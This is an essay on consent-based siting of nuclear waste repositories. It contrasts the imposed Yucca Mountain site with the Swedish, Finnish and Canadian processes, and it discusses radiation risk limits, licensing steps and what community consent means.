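# Consent-based siting of nuclear waste repositories as a model for public acceptance of risk

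## What is a nuclear waste repository, and why do governments ask communities to accept one?

A nuclear waste repository is a facility several hundred metres underground where a country intends to place its spent fuel permanently. Spent fuel is nuclear fuel that has been removed from a reactor after use. It is highly radioactive, and parts of it stay hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. Most countries with nuclear power plan to build a repository, and several, including Sweden, Finland and Canada, have asked local communities to agree before settling on a site, an approach usually called consent-based siting. Governments adopted it only after decades in which officials or companies chose a site first and then tried to win over the people who lived there.

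### Spent fuel and the barriers around it

Reactor fuel starts as ceramic pellets of low-enriched uranium oxide, stacked in rods that are bundled into assemblies. An assembly spends roughly five years in the reactor, according to Ialenti's *What America Owes The Nuclear Future*, an essay that draws on his time at the U.S. Department of Energy. It comes out hot and has to cool for decades at or near the surface before burial. The United States has accumulated about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel and adds some 2,000 tonnes a year.

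This material doesn't become safe on a single date, because it is a mixture of substances that decay at different rates. Substances such as caesium-137, with a half-life of about 30 years, give off much of the early radiation and mostly decay within a few centuries. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of just over 24,000 years, so the amount takes about 240,000 years (ten half-lives) to fall to a thousandth of its original level. Reprocessing, which separates out plutonium and uranium for reuse, would shrink the volume but still leave waste that needs burial.

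A nuclear waste repository has to keep waste isolated without the guarding and repair that surface storage needs. SKB, the company that will build the Swedish repository, relies on three barriers. The first is a canister with a corrosion-resistant copper shell around a load-bearing iron insert. The second is the bentonite clay around the canister, which swells as it takes up groundwater and closes the gaps, so that water hardly flows past the copper and dissolved material can move outwards only slowly. The third is the rock, which keeps the waste away from people and weather and slows whatever gets through the other barriers. If a canister leaks, the clay and rock should still delay the release while the radioactivity declines. According to Payne's *Principles for siting a nuclear waste repository* (2026), the Swedish plan has 60 kilometres of tunnels, 500 metres down, with room for more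 than 6,000 canisters. Payne, who helped to redesign the British siting process, expects Finland's repository to be the first in operation, in late 2026 or early 2027.

### Who decides what

Choosing a repository site involves three parties in every country. The implementer, such as SKB in Sweden, Posiva in Finland or the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) in Canada, looks for the site and builds the repository. The regulator is the public authority that judges whether the design is safe enough to license. The host community is the municipality or Indigenous nation whose agreement the process requires. The regulator and the community decide separately, so either can reject a site that the other would accept.

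A typical process begins when a community expresses interest or the implementer approaches it. The implementer studies existing maps and records, then drills boreholes. If the rock looks suitable, the community states its willingness to host the repository, by vote or council decision, and the implementer applies for a licence. The order of these two steps varies by country. After construction and trial operation, the operator places canisters for decades, then closes the repository by filling and sealing the tunnels.

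Licensing alone can take a decade. SKB applied in 2011, and the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority endorsed the application on 23 January 2018, according to the regulator's *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel*. On the same day, a court reviewing the project under environmental law told the government that SKB first had to supply more evidence on how long the copper would last. SKB did so in 2019. The regulator examined two further studies of the canister materials in 2021 and did not change its view. The government granted the licence in January 2022, on condition that the regulator carry out further reviews before routine operation.

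### How large is the risk?

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2009) requires that a repository, after closure, pose an annual risk of harm of no more than one in a million to a representative person in the most exposed group. Harm means cancer, whether or not it is fatal, and hereditary effects, so the limit is stricter than a one-in-a-million limit on the annual risk of death.

The regulator also gives the factor that links dose to risk: 7.3 per cent per sievert, the sievert being the unit of radiation dose. Dividing the risk limit by that factor gives the yearly dose it allows:

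0.000001 ÷ 0.073 per sievert ≈ 0.000014 sievert, or 0.014 millisievert (mSv) a year.

For comparison, radioactive substances in food and water give a person in Sweden about 0.2 mSv a year, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Radiation environment in Sweden*, and indoor radon gives a non-smoker about another 0.2 mSv. The repository limit is roughly a thirtieth of that total. The full natural background is higher still, since it includes cosmic rays and radiation from the ground. The limit is close to the 0.01 mSv that Swedes typically receive from caesium-137, mostly from fallout. A person exposed at the limit every year for 80 years would run an added risk of about 1 in 12,500.

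That risk is small, but it is an average over possible outcomes, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of receiving 1.4 mSv in a year counts the same as a certain dose of 0.014 mSv. Where only a few people are exposed, such as a household that drinks from a drilled well, the regulator accepts a calculated risk ten times higher, which corresponds to about 0.14 mSv. Accidental drilling into the repository is analysed separately, and the implementer need not report the direct consequences for the drillers. Other rules cover the decades of operation. The conversion factor is also an estimate, and Public Health England's *Ionising radiation* acknowledges several scientific uncertainties about cancer risk at low doses.

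The regulator considers that a risk analysis can be highly credible for about 1,000 years. It wants the calculation to cover roughly 100,000 years, long enough to include an ice age, and up to a million years where that helps improve the design. Beyond 100,000 years, it calls a strict comparison with the limit "not meaningful".

A host community has to accept a very low calculated risk, plus the possibility that the calculation is wrong in ways no one alive today will discover. Few residents can check the modelling, so they have to decide whether they trust the people who did it. That trust depends a good deal on how the decision to drill in their district was made.

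### Yucca Mountain

U.S. federal officials looked at possible repository sites in the 1960s and 1970s and repeatedly met resistance from the states. The U.S. Congress' *Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982* (1983) was supposed to make the search orderly. The Department of Energy would carry out the program, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would regulate it. A state could veto a site within its borders, but Congress could override the veto by a simple majority in both houses.

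The department assessed ten sites in six states and by 1986 had narrowed them to three, in Washington, Texas and Nevada. All three met local opposition, and the cost of studying them kept rising. In December 1987 Congress amended the Act and told the department to study only the Nevada site, Yucca Mountain. Nevadans called the amendment the "Screw Nevada Bill". According to the common account, which Payne repeats as a story rather than an established fact, the Speaker of the House, a Texan, and the majority leader, from Washington, used their influence to spare their own states.

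The Washington Examiner's *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* lists the features that persuaded many scientists the site was suitable: remoteness, a dry climate, a deep water table and stable volcanic rock. Nevada objected, citing earthquakes, volcanoes and water seeping through the mountain. After 1987 the department could no longer show that Yucca Mountain was better than the alternatives, because it had stopped studying them, and even a favorable result would have looked arranged in advance.

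By 2002 the department had spent 12 years and $6.8 billion studying the site, PBS (2002) reported, and the Energy Secretary declared it "scientifically sound and suitable". The League of Conservation Voters, which campaigned against the project, cites a federal review board that had rated the technical basis for the department's performance estimates "weak to moderate" weeks earlier. President Bush approved the site on 15 February, and Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed it on 8 April, which gave Congress 90 legislative days to respond, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2002). In May the House voted 306 to 117 to override the veto. The Senate followed by voice vote on 9 July, after a procedural roll call of 60 to 39 had decided the matter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs Nevada Nuclear Waste Site*. The override became law on 23 July as the U.S. Congress' *Public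 Law 107–200* (2002), a single sentence that approves the site and notes the governor's disapproval.

The repository was not built, even though Nevada had lost at every step. The department applied for a licence in June 2008. The Obama administration then cut the funding, citing Nevada's continued opposition, and moved to withdraw the application in March 2010. Ialenti attributes the cut to pressure from Harry Reid, a Nevada senator. Holt (2021) found in *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal*, a report for Congress, that lawmakers had provided no new money for the project since the 2010 fiscal year. They have not repealed the 1987 choice either, so Yucca Mountain remains the only candidate site authorised by law, according to the Congressional Research Service.

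The government spent more than $15 billion on the site, according to Brookings' *The enduring dilemma of managing American high-level nuclear waste*. It had promised to start taking spent fuel from power companies by 31 January 1998. It missed that date, the companies sued, and taxpayers have since paid them more than $12 billion, according to Ialenti, with projected liabilities of about $39 billion to $44 billion.

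Defenders of the project can fairly object that none of this proves the site was bad. The regulator's staff concluded in October 2014 that the design would meet the safety standards once sealed, although they advised against authorising construction until the department had secured land and water rights and completed an environmental study. Nevada and others had raised as many as 300 issues for the licensing hearings, and nobody has ruled on them. I think the defenders are roughly right that a change of president stopped a repository that might well have earned its licence. That is also the problem with siting by decree, because a repository needs money and political support through decades of elections, and an unwilling state can stop it by winning once.

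### The case for consent

After halting Yucca Mountain, the Obama administration appointed the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future to propose a new policy. The commission's *Report to the Secretary of Energy* (2012) took no position on Yucca Mountain itself. It opposed forcing a site on a state or community mainly for practical reasons, arguing that doing so "will take longer, cost more, and have lower odds of ultimate success".

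The commission recommended a process that was "adaptive, staged, and consent-based". Communities would volunteer, or the implementer would approach places that looked suitable. The implementer would offer substantial incentives and negotiate a legally enforceable agreement with the community, perhaps for years. The commission also wanted a new organisation to run the programme, because the Department of Energy's record had not inspired trust. It left each potential host to define consent for itself, but suggested that a good gauge would be whether the affected state, tribal and local governments were willing to sign legally binding agreements.

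The commissioners admitted that this would seem slow and open-ended. They suggested allowing 15 to 20 years to find, study and license a site, and argued that trying to take a short cut would probably cause more delay, which was hard to dispute after Yucca Mountain.

Their evidence for the positive claim was weaker. It came from successful siting efforts, including a repository for defence waste in New Mexico and the programmes in Finland and Sweden. Looking only at successes cannot show how often consent-based siting fails, and voluntary processes have collapsed in Britain and elsewhere. Switzerland poses the opposite problem for the theory. Payne, who advocates consent, notes that the Swiss never planned to ask a community's permission. They looked for the best geology and held long discussions with the people affected along the way. The safer conclusion is that imposing a site on a determined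 opponent tends to fail and that asking first improves the odds, though nobody has measured by how much.

### What counts as consent

Consent-based siting means choosing a site only where the designated host communities agree, after a period of study in which they can leave. A full version has these parts:

- The community volunteers, or accepts an invitation, to be studied. This commits it to nothing further.
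- It receives money and time to hire its own advisers.
- It has a right of withdrawal, a promise in policy or contract that it may leave before a stated point. In some countries it also has a veto, a power in law to stop the project at a defined decision.
- It states its willingness formally, by vote or by council decision.
- It signs a hosting agreement with the implementer that sets payments, duties and conditions.
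- The regulator judges safety separately, and the community's yes does not lower the standard.

Real programmes often lack one or more of these, and people then use "consent" to mean something weaker. Consultation means officials ask for views but can disregard them. Nevada had this under the 1982 Act, which has whole sections on consulting states and tribes. Tolerance means putting up with something because objecting seems useless or too burdensome. Many American towns near reactors are in this position, since spent fuel has stayed beside them for decades and they never agreed to keep it indefinitely. Acceptance is an attitude that pollsters can measure, and a region may come to accept a repository without ever having been asked about it.

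Consent is an act in which a body with the authority to refuse agrees to stated terms at a known moment, allowing the implementer to do something it could not do before. It can exist without general acceptance, as when a council votes yes and a large minority of residents stays opposed. The practical test is what happens after a refusal. When Nevada's governor refused, Congress overrode him within four months. Eurajoki, the Finnish municipality that agreed to host a repository, held a legally binding veto, so its refusal would have stopped the project there.

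## How did Sweden and Finland get local approval?

Sweden and Finland each won the agreement of a municipality that already had nuclear reactors. Two councils voted to host a repository, Eurajoki on Finland's west coast in January 2000 and Östhammar, north of Stockholm, in October 2020. Both had the power to refuse. Both countries also plan to use the same system of copper, clay and rock, which Swedish engineers developed, so their approaches differ mainly in how the implementers looked for a site and when the politicians had to decide.

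### Drilling without asking

Sweden's search for a repository site began with a 1977 law that let power companies fuel a new reactor only if they guaranteed safe disposal of its waste. The companies had reactors nearly finished, so they quickly produced a disposal design and put SKB in charge of carrying it out. *Stakeholder Involvement in Swedish Nuclear Waste Management* (Elam and Sundqvist, 2006) traces what happened next. SKB, the regulators and the two candidate municipalities helped pay for the research, but Elam and Sundqvist are often blunt about SKB's failures.

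After a national referendum in 1980, Sweden's Parliament allowed six more reactors to start and promised to phase out nuclear power by 2010. National politicians were then glad to avoid the subject. The government soon approved the disposal design, but nobody had found a site for the repository.

A state agency, and from 1981 SKB, searched for the best bedrock in Sweden. By 1985 they had investigated about ten places, chosen on geology alone. They described the drilling as basic research, with no link to choosing a site. Residents didn't believe them, and groups formed to stop the drilling at seventeen of the planned locations. Many of the protesters had just voted against nuclear power and lost.

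The best-known group opposed drilling at Kynnefjäll, an upland near the west coast. From 21 April 1980 to 8 February 2000, its members watched the approach roads day and night from a small cottage, and the site was never drilled.

The Kynnefjäll group's main complaint was about authority. It wanted to know who controlled the land and why a minority should carry the risks of a programme it had never supported, questions that better geological evidence could not have answered. The agencies, however, thought the protesters had no facts and were arguing from emotion.

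In the same years SKB had little trouble siting two other waste facilities. An interim store for the country's spent fuel opened beside the Oskarshamn reactors in 1985, and a repository for less radioactive waste opened beside the Forsmark reactors in Östhammar in 1988. SKB consulted very little by later standards, and Östhammar's council approved the repository there because it believed a municipality must trust the experts. Critics of nuclear waste plans were mostly saving their effort for the spent fuel repository. Oskarshamn was also more supportive of nuclear power than most places. In 1980, 30.3 per cent of its voters had opposed expanding nuclear power, against 38.7 per cent nationally.

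### The letter of 1992

By 1992 SKB was looking for rock that was good enough, in a municipality that would agree to take part, rather than for the best rock in Sweden. That October it wrote to every municipality to ask whether it would like a feasibility study. This was a desk study of geological records, transport, land use and likely effects on jobs. It involved no deep drilling and committed the municipality to nothing further.

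An opponent could fairly call "good enough" a lower standard than the one SKB had started with. The nuclear regulator at the time had already faced this complaint in the 1980s, over the waste facility at Forsmark. It replied that the law let it judge only whether a site was safe enough, so it could not propose a better one. It also thought that engineering could make up for less-than-ideal rock, at a higher construction cost. Any country that limits its search to willing communities has to take roughly this position, because the best rock may be in a community that refuses.

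Only two municipalities, Storuman and Malå, went as far as a feasibility study in response to the letter. Both were in the thinly populated north and had no reactors. Each then held a referendum on whether SKB could continue. About 71 per cent voted no in Storuman in September 1995, and about 54 per cent voted no in Malå two years later. SKB left both places.

This was the only open call for volunteers in either country, and it produced no host. It may still have helped, because SKB withdrew after two communities said no, which gave later councils reason to believe that a refusal would be respected. It is hard to tell how much this swayed them, since they also had other reasons to take part.

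### Back to the reactor towns

In 1995, before the Malå vote, SKB began approaching municipalities that already hosted nuclear facilities. Varberg, which has the Ringhals reactors, declined. Oskarshamn, Östhammar and Nyköping, home of the old Studsvik research site, agreed to feasibility studies, and some of their neighbours joined them. Including the two in the north, eight municipalities took part over eight years.

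The three nuclear municipalities that "came forward" after 1995 were the same three that SKB had listed more than a decade earlier, when it had not asked anyone to volunteer. Elam and Sundqvist report that in the early 1980s, when SKB was deciding where to put its other waste facilities, it rejected the rock at two of the country's power stations, Barsebäck and Ringhals. That left Forsmark, the Oskarshamn reactor site and Studsvik as possible locations.

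SKB also needed each council's agreement for the next step, drilling deep boreholes. Östhammar and Oskarshamn agreed by large majorities. Nyköping refused, as did Tierp, a neighbour of Östhammar that had no reactors. Site investigations began in the two willing municipalities in 2002.

For the next seven years SKB had two serious candidates. In June 2009 it chose Forsmark, mainly because the rock there is dry at repository depth and has few fractures that carry water. Oskarshamn would get the plant that seals the fuel into canisters. In 1984 the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation had argued that Forsmark had worse rock than Oskarshamn or Studsvik. The society was discussing a shallow facility under the seabed, so both judgements could be right, but a resident who had followed the matter for 25 years could reasonably have wanted a second opinion.

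### The vote in Östhammar

SKB applied for its licence in March 2011. Östhammar planned an advisory referendum for March 2018, but called it off after the environmental court objected that January over the copper canisters. Residents therefore never voted directly on the repository. The council approved it on 13 October 2020, with 38 members in favour, 7 against and 3 abstaining.

The councillors had the regulator's endorsement and SKB's extra evidence, so they knew far more about the safety case than their predecessors had when they agreed to the first studies. Some scientists still disputed how well the copper would resist corrosion. The government announced the repository permit on 27 January 2022, along with one for the canister plant in Oskarshamn (Radwaste Solutions, *Sweden issues permits for spent fuel repository, encapsulation plant*, 2022).

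Residents of two northern Swedish municipalities rejected the project in referendums, and elected councillors approved it in a third, Östhammar. The two municipalities that voted had no nuclear industry, and nobody knows how Östhammar's residents would have voted in 2018, so these results don't show that councils are more willing than voters to accept a repository.

### Finland worked from a list

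In 1983 the Finnish government set a timetable that required the power companies to choose a site by the end of 2000. TVO, which runs the Olkiluoto reactors in Eurajoki, screened the whole country for suitable blocks of rock instead of putting out an open call, and narrowed the results to about a hundred areas. In 1987 it began field studies at five sites. It included Olkiluoto largely because the reactors and their fuel were already there.

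By 1992 TVO had cut the five candidates to three: Olkiluoto and two places without reactors, in Kuhmo and Äänekoski. The plant at Loviisa, Finland's other reactor town, had been sending its spent fuel to Russia until a 1994 change in the law ended exports. TVO and the plant's owner, now called Fortum, then set up a joint company, Posiva, to deal with the waste from both, and Posiva added Loviisa as a fourth candidate in 1997.

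Posiva studied the four sites in detail and found all of them suitable, so practical matters counted for more than geology in the choice. Most of the spent fuel was at Olkiluoto, so building there meant less transport, and the site had plenty of room. Surveys also found more support in Eurajoki and Loviisa than in Kuhmo and Äänekoski. In 1999 Posiva applied to build at Olkiluoto.

Eurajoki's council accepted reactors in the 1970s, but for years it officially opposed keeping spent fuel there permanently. It reversed this position in the mid-1990s, after Finland had begun to end spent fuel exports and it had become clear that the fuel would have to stay somewhere in the country. Financial benefits also mattered, including a later agreement with Posiva over the Vuojoki manor house. In January 2000 the council approved the repository by 20 votes to 7.

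### The Decision-in-Principle

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act requires a political decision before a company can get a licence to build a major nuclear facility. The government has to find that the project is in line with "the overall good of society", and this finding is the Decision-in-Principle. For a repository, the procedure ran as follows:

1. The implementer applies to the government and names a site.
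2. The regulator, the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK), gives a preliminary opinion on whether the facility could be safe.
3. The municipality states whether it is in favour. If it says no, the government cannot approve the site.
4. The government decides whether the project serves the overall good of society.
5. Parliament accepts or rejects that decision. It cannot amend it.
6. The implementer can then apply for a construction licence and, years later, an operating licence.

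Finland's Parliament ratified the decision for a repository at Olkiluoto on 18 May 2001, after the local council and the government had both agreed, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Stepwise Decision Making in Finland*. The vote was 159 to 3. A year later Parliament approved a new reactor by only 107 to 92, so many members who opposed more nuclear power must have supported the repository. Sweden had also separated the two issues after its 1980 referendum, when waste disposal became a problem to solve whatever people thought of reactors.

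This order lets an implementer learn whether it has political permission before it spends the largest sums. Posiva could plan for decades because of the 2001 vote. The U.S. Department of Energy never had that assurance at Yucca Mountain.

The drawback is that the municipality decides early, on a preliminary safety opinion. Posiva received its construction licence in November 2015, almost 16 years after Eurajoki's vote, and its operating licence nearly 11 years after that. The council had no second veto at either stage, so the councillors of 2000 were relying on the regulator, STUK, to catch problems after their vote. STUK and its outside experts have put more than 250 person-years into supervising and assessing the project since 2000, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and most of that work came after Eurajoki had agreed.

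Östhammar's council had better information because it waited for the regulator's opinion. Waiting also left SKB at risk of a refusal for longer. SKB spent seven years on investigation and nine on licensing before it knew whether Östhammar would agree.

### Where the projects stand in late 2026

The Finnish government granted Posiva an operating licence on 22 October 2026, the first anywhere for a spent fuel repository, according to Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026). Construction began 22 years earlier, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). That figure counts from 2004, when Posiva began digging the research tunnels that it later extended into the repository, known as Onkalo. Work under the construction licence began in December 2016.

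The safety review took much longer than planned. Posiva applied at the end of 2021, and the ministry asked STUK for an opinion by the end of 2023. STUK gave its opinion on 4 August 2026, finding that the facility met the legal safety requirements. World Nuclear News' *Regulator in final stages of Finnish repository licence review* quotes an earlier statement in which STUK blamed part of the delay on "deficiencies and inconsistencies" in Posiva's material. Posiva had also changed parts of the design, which gave STUK more documents to check. The delay was awkward for Posiva but mildly reassuring for Eurajoki, because STUK evidently did not treat the political decision of 2001 as a reason to hurry.

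Under the terms reported in World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), Posiva may dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of spent fuel, measured by its uranium content, from the Olkiluoto and Loviisa plants. This will fill about 3,300 canisters. Posiva plans to place at most 60 a year until the 2120s, when it will backfill and close the tunnels and responsibility will pass to the state. It must give STUK an updated long-term safety case within ten years. The licence runs only to the end of 2070, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026), so a future government will have to decide whether the work can continue.

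Posiva cannot start yet because it has tests to finish, and STUK still has to inspect the facility and confirm that it is ready. In August, Posiva drilled an 8.4-metre-deep hole, the first meant for a canister of real spent fuel (*Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository*, Nuclear News, 2026). It had hoped to be ready by the end of the year, but declined to give a start date when the licence arrived.

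Sweden is at least a decade behind Finland. The environmental court granted SKB a detailed permit on 24 October 2024, and SKB broke ground at Forsmark on 15 January 2025. Two environmental groups, including Östhammar's nature conservation society, and a private individual appealed against the permit (Östhammars kommun, 2026). The Supreme Court left it standing in October 2025, according to the municipality's bulletin, *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan* (2026).

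So far SKB has worked only on the surface, felling trees, filling in an area of water and starting work on a rock store, a water treatment plant and a bridge across the power station's cooling canal. It cannot excavate rock for the repository until the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority approves the preliminary safety report SKB submitted in January 2025. In February 2026 the regulator sent out draft conditions for comment, including one on how SKB should handle information before it seals the repository. According to the autumn bulletin from Östhammars kommun (2026), the approval was still outstanding.

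SKB expects to start blasting underground in 2027, according to the April minutes of a local safety board in Oskarshamn (Lokala säkerhetsnämnden, *Protokoll*, 2026). Vattenfall, a state-owned power company and part-owner of SKB, estimates in *One of the world's first final repositories for spent nuclear fuel* that the first canisters will follow at the end of the 2030s. Excavation will continue in stages until the 2080s.

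These dates make the American Blue Ribbon Commission's allowance of 15 to 20 years look optimistic. Finland took 32 years from the start of screening to the construction licence. Sweden took 29 years from SKB's letter to the government permit, and the regulator has still not cleared SKB to dig.

### Competition and contest

Sweden considered two candidate sites until 2009, and opposition to the repository has continued. Milkas (2025), a group from the anti-nuclear movement, still argues that rock with water moving through it is not a good enough barrier. Critics argued their case in the environmental court and had some success there in 2018. The dispute delayed SKB by years, but it also meant that people with no stake in the project had examined the safety case in public before the council voted.

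Protest groups formed at Finland's candidate sites, but they never built a national campaign on the Swedish scale, and the detailed safety questions were mostly handled between Posiva, the waste company, and STUK, the regulator. Supporters can point out that STUK demanded better answers from Posiva without a court telling it to. A sceptic might reply that a municipality in this position relies heavily on one agency. Both points are fair, and the Finnish arrangement looks sensible only where people have good reason to trust the regulator.

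World Nuclear News reported that Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, credited the operating licence to expertise, "the stability of the society" and a predictable environment for the work. He may well be right, since Finland kept to roughly the same plan for more than 40 years, which no government can promise at the outset.

### Did volunteering produce the result?

Sweden and Finland are good examples of consent-based siting if consent means that the host community could refuse. They are much weaker evidence that an implementer should issue an invitation and wait for communities to volunteer.

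In both countries, the implementer narrowed the list of possible sites before any municipality agreed to host the repository. Finland's power companies chose the candidates, and they included Eurajoki while its council was still officially opposed. Sweden invited volunteers, but both municipalities that went through with a study then voted no. SKB found its host by approaching municipalities it already knew. Östhammar agreed to each stage and could have refused, as Tierp did, but SKB had made the approach and had run a waste facility there since 1988.

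Familiarity with nuclear power seems a better explanation. Elam and Sundqvist describe the "nuclear oases" strategy, in which developers expand where people already live beside nuclear plants, because those people tend to support the industry even when the rest of the country doesn't. Residents have neighbours who work at the plant, and the spent fuel is often already there, so a repository may look to them like an improvement on the present store. The strategy also means that a developer seeks approval from the people whose jobs and tax revenue depend on it most.

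This explanation also has gaps. Varberg had reactors but refused even a feasibility study, and Nyköping had a nuclear research site but dropped out. Eurajoki had reactors throughout the years when its council opposed a repository. Living beside a nuclear plant made agreement more likely, but councils still used their freedom to say no. Several would probably have fought SKB if it had tried to proceed anyway, as residents did in the 1980s.

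Eurajoki and Östhammar show at most that a town with reactors and the power to refuse a repository may agree to one. Because both towns met both conditions, they cannot show which mattered more. Storuman and Malå could refuse but had no reactors, and they voted no. Separating the two conditions would require a place that agreed despite having no nuclear industry. Canada has such a place, but Sweden and Finland do not.

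## How did Canada choose Ignace and Wabigoon Lake?

Canada selected a repository site on 28 November 2024, after a 14-year search limited to places where a community had asked to learn more. The site is in northwestern Ontario, 21 kilometres from the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation and 43 kilometres from the Township of Ignace, the two host communities on either side of it, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Notice of early decision with reasons* (2026). Neither host has a nuclear plant. Both agreed to go ahead on the understanding that the project still faced a full review. Since June 2026 the federal government has been considering a step that could change what it decides in its part of that review.

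### A plan before a place

The Seaborn panel, which examined Canada's concept for disposing of spent fuel, found in 1998 that the concept lacked demonstrated public support. Under the Nuclear Fuel Waste Act of 2002, the companies that produce the waste set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO). The Narwhal, a Canadian environmental news outlet, lists these companies as Ontario Power Generation, New Brunswick Power and Hydro-Québec. It puts the cost of the repository at C$26 billion, all of which the owners of the waste pay.

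A three-year national dialogue with Indigenous peoples and other Canadians followed. In 2007 the government chose Adaptive Phased Management, a plan described in the Government of Canada's *Deep Geological Repository*. The spent fuel would go in a repository, in suitable rock, at a place with "willing and informed host communities". Consent was part of the national plan three years before the search for a site began.

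Sweden had done this in the opposite order, drilling first and asking municipalities later. The Canadian order meant that no town had to debate burial in general while wondering whether its own land would be drilled. The drawback was that a community joining the search after 2010 could decide whether to host a repository but couldn't reopen whether a repository was the right answer, and an organisation set up by the waste producers was in charge of carrying out the plan.

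### From 22 communities to two areas

The NWMO opened the siting process in 2010. It ran in six steps:

1. **Expression of interest.** A community asked to learn about the project and explore whether it might host it.
2. **Screening.** The NWMO made a first check of whether the area could be suitable.
3. **Studies.** Technical work became more intensive at each stage. The NWMO also held discussions with the community, its neighbours and the First Nations in whose traditional territories the possible sites lay.
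4. **Partnership.** The NWMO worked towards agreements with the municipality and the First Nation closest to each site.
5. **Willingness.** Each prospective host decided, through its own process, whether to go ahead.
6. **Selection.** The NWMO chose one site from those that were still suitable and had willing hosts.

Twenty-two communities came forward, whereas in Sweden only two went as far as a study after SKB's letter. By 2020 the NWMO had narrowed the search to two areas in Ontario. One contained Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. The other, near Lake Huron, contained the municipality of South Bruce and the Saugeen Ojibway Nation.

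An area could leave the list for technical reasons, such as unsuitable rock, or for social reasons, such as opposition from a neighbour or a First Nation. If the NWMO left an area because people objected, that is evidence that it respected a refusal, but a removal for poor rock doesn't show whether people would have agreed. The NWMO's *The Nuclear Waste Management Organization selects site for Canada's deep geological repository* (2024) attributes the narrowing to both technical studies and engagement, but doesn't say how many areas were removed for each reason. The figure of 22 therefore shows that an open invitation can attract a good deal of curiosity, but it can't be used as a rate of consent or refusal.

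Under the rules, a willing municipality with good rock could also lose its place because the First Nation on whose territory the site lay had not agreed. This is roughly what happened to South Bruce.

### Why Ignace and not South Bruce

Ignace confirmed its willingness in July 2024, after a community vote. South Bruce was also willing. The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation announced on 18 November that its members had voted to continue. The Saugeen Ojibway Nation was still "not yet decided" on 20 November, and the NWMO chose Ignace and Wabigoon Lake on 28 November.

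Fred Kuntz, a spokesperson for the NWMO, told The Narwhal that both sites were technically suitable and that waste could travel safely to either. The NWMO picked the Ignace site because it "didn't see a path to an agreement with Saugeen Ojibway Nation". The formal announcement left out this reason and attributed the choice to a safe site and hosts who understood and supported the project.

The last and most important elimination was therefore for social reasons. The NWMO had two sites with acceptable rock, and it chose between them based on the state of its relations with two First Nations. In Sweden, two municipalities had let SKB investigate, so SKB was free to choose the site with drier rock. The Canadian choice does not show that Ignace has the best geology in Canada, or even better geology than South Bruce.

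The Saugeen Ojibway Nation was still undecided when the NWMO chose Ignace and Wabigoon Lake. A critic could say that the NWMO's timing in effect turned this indecision into a refusal, and that making two candidates compete puts pressure on both to answer quickly. The NWMO can reply that it had concentrated on these two areas for four years and could not wait indefinitely. The reply seems reasonable, and treating an undecided nation as a willing one would have been much worse. Still, the episode shows that a community's right to take its time is limited in practice when another candidate is ready.

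The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation said in its statement of 18 November that the yes vote "does not signify approval of the project". The vote allowed in-depth environmental and technical assessments to begin, so that the nation could find out whether the site was safe and suitable. The nation will also run its own Regulatory Assessment and Approval Process, based on Anishinaabe values and laws, and the NWMO has agreed to comply with the conditions it sets.

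### The federal assessment

A repository in Canada also needs federal approval. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) licenses nuclear facilities, and the Impact Assessment Agency examines a project's wider effects on the environment, health, society and Indigenous rights. The two bodies are working on a combined assessment.

It began in January 2026, when the agency invited comments on the NWMO's initial project description. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Public notice* (2026) describes a facility for about 5.9 million bundles of spent fuel, operating for about 160 years. A bundle is about the size of a fire log. Canada had roughly three million of them in 2020 and adds about 90,000 a year, so the remaining space would last:

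(5,900,000 − 3,000,000) ÷ 90,000 ≈ 32 years from 2020.

Nearly half the fuel that the host communities are considering did not yet exist in 2020. The government says the repository is only for fuel from existing reactors, but its June 2026 nuclear strategy calls for ten new large reactors, according to Mondaq's *New Can-Do CANDU Energy*. Adding their waste would make the repository a different project from the one the two communities agreed to study.

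On 18 March the agency decided that the project needed further assessment and referred it to an independent review panel. The law requires a panel for projects of this kind, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Notice of referral to review panel* (2026). The agency and the CNSC published draft guidelines in April and took comments until 10 May. On 3 July the agency issued the final guidelines and formally began the assessment, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Notice of commencement of an impact assessment* (2026). The NWMO now has to follow those guidelines to write an Impact Statement, a large study of the project's likely effects.

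The scope of that study was in dispute. Opponents reported that the NWMO had wanted it to leave out long-distance transport and long-term safety, and that the agency had refused. Wendy O'Connor of We the Nuclear Free North, a coalition that opposes the repository, called the guidelines "a reasonable set of requirements" in a statement carried by Wawa-news, a local news site. But she was disappointed that the NWMO would not have to present alternatives to the project. The government had chosen among the alternatives in 2007, and the assessment would not revisit that choice.

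### The proposal to list the repository

On 24 June, nine days before the full assessment began, federal ministers announced that they were considering listing the repository as a project of national interest, which could overtake the assessment. They were considering a highway in the Northwest Territories and a road and port in Nunavut for the same listing.

The Building Canada Act, which Parliament passed in June 2025 to speed up large projects, allows cabinet to list a project by adding it to a schedule of the Act. Mondaq's *Bill C-5 and the Building Canada Act* describes the steps required first. The responsible minister must consult Indigenous peoples whose constitutional rights the project may harm. The government must also consult the province and publish a notice in the *Canada Gazette*, its official newspaper, at least 30 days before a listing takes effect.

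The government must then issue one document that counts as every federal authorisation the project would have needed. According to MLT Aikins' *Cold Lake First Nation Challenges The Pacific Link Pipeline* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the first listing, the law treats the project as approved, and the rest of the regulatory process deals only with the conditions for building and operating it. The Minister of One Canadian Economy's *Canada Initiates Process to List Major Projects under the Building Canada Act* (2026) likewise says that listing would move the regulatory focus "from 'whether' the project should proceed to 'how' it will proceed".

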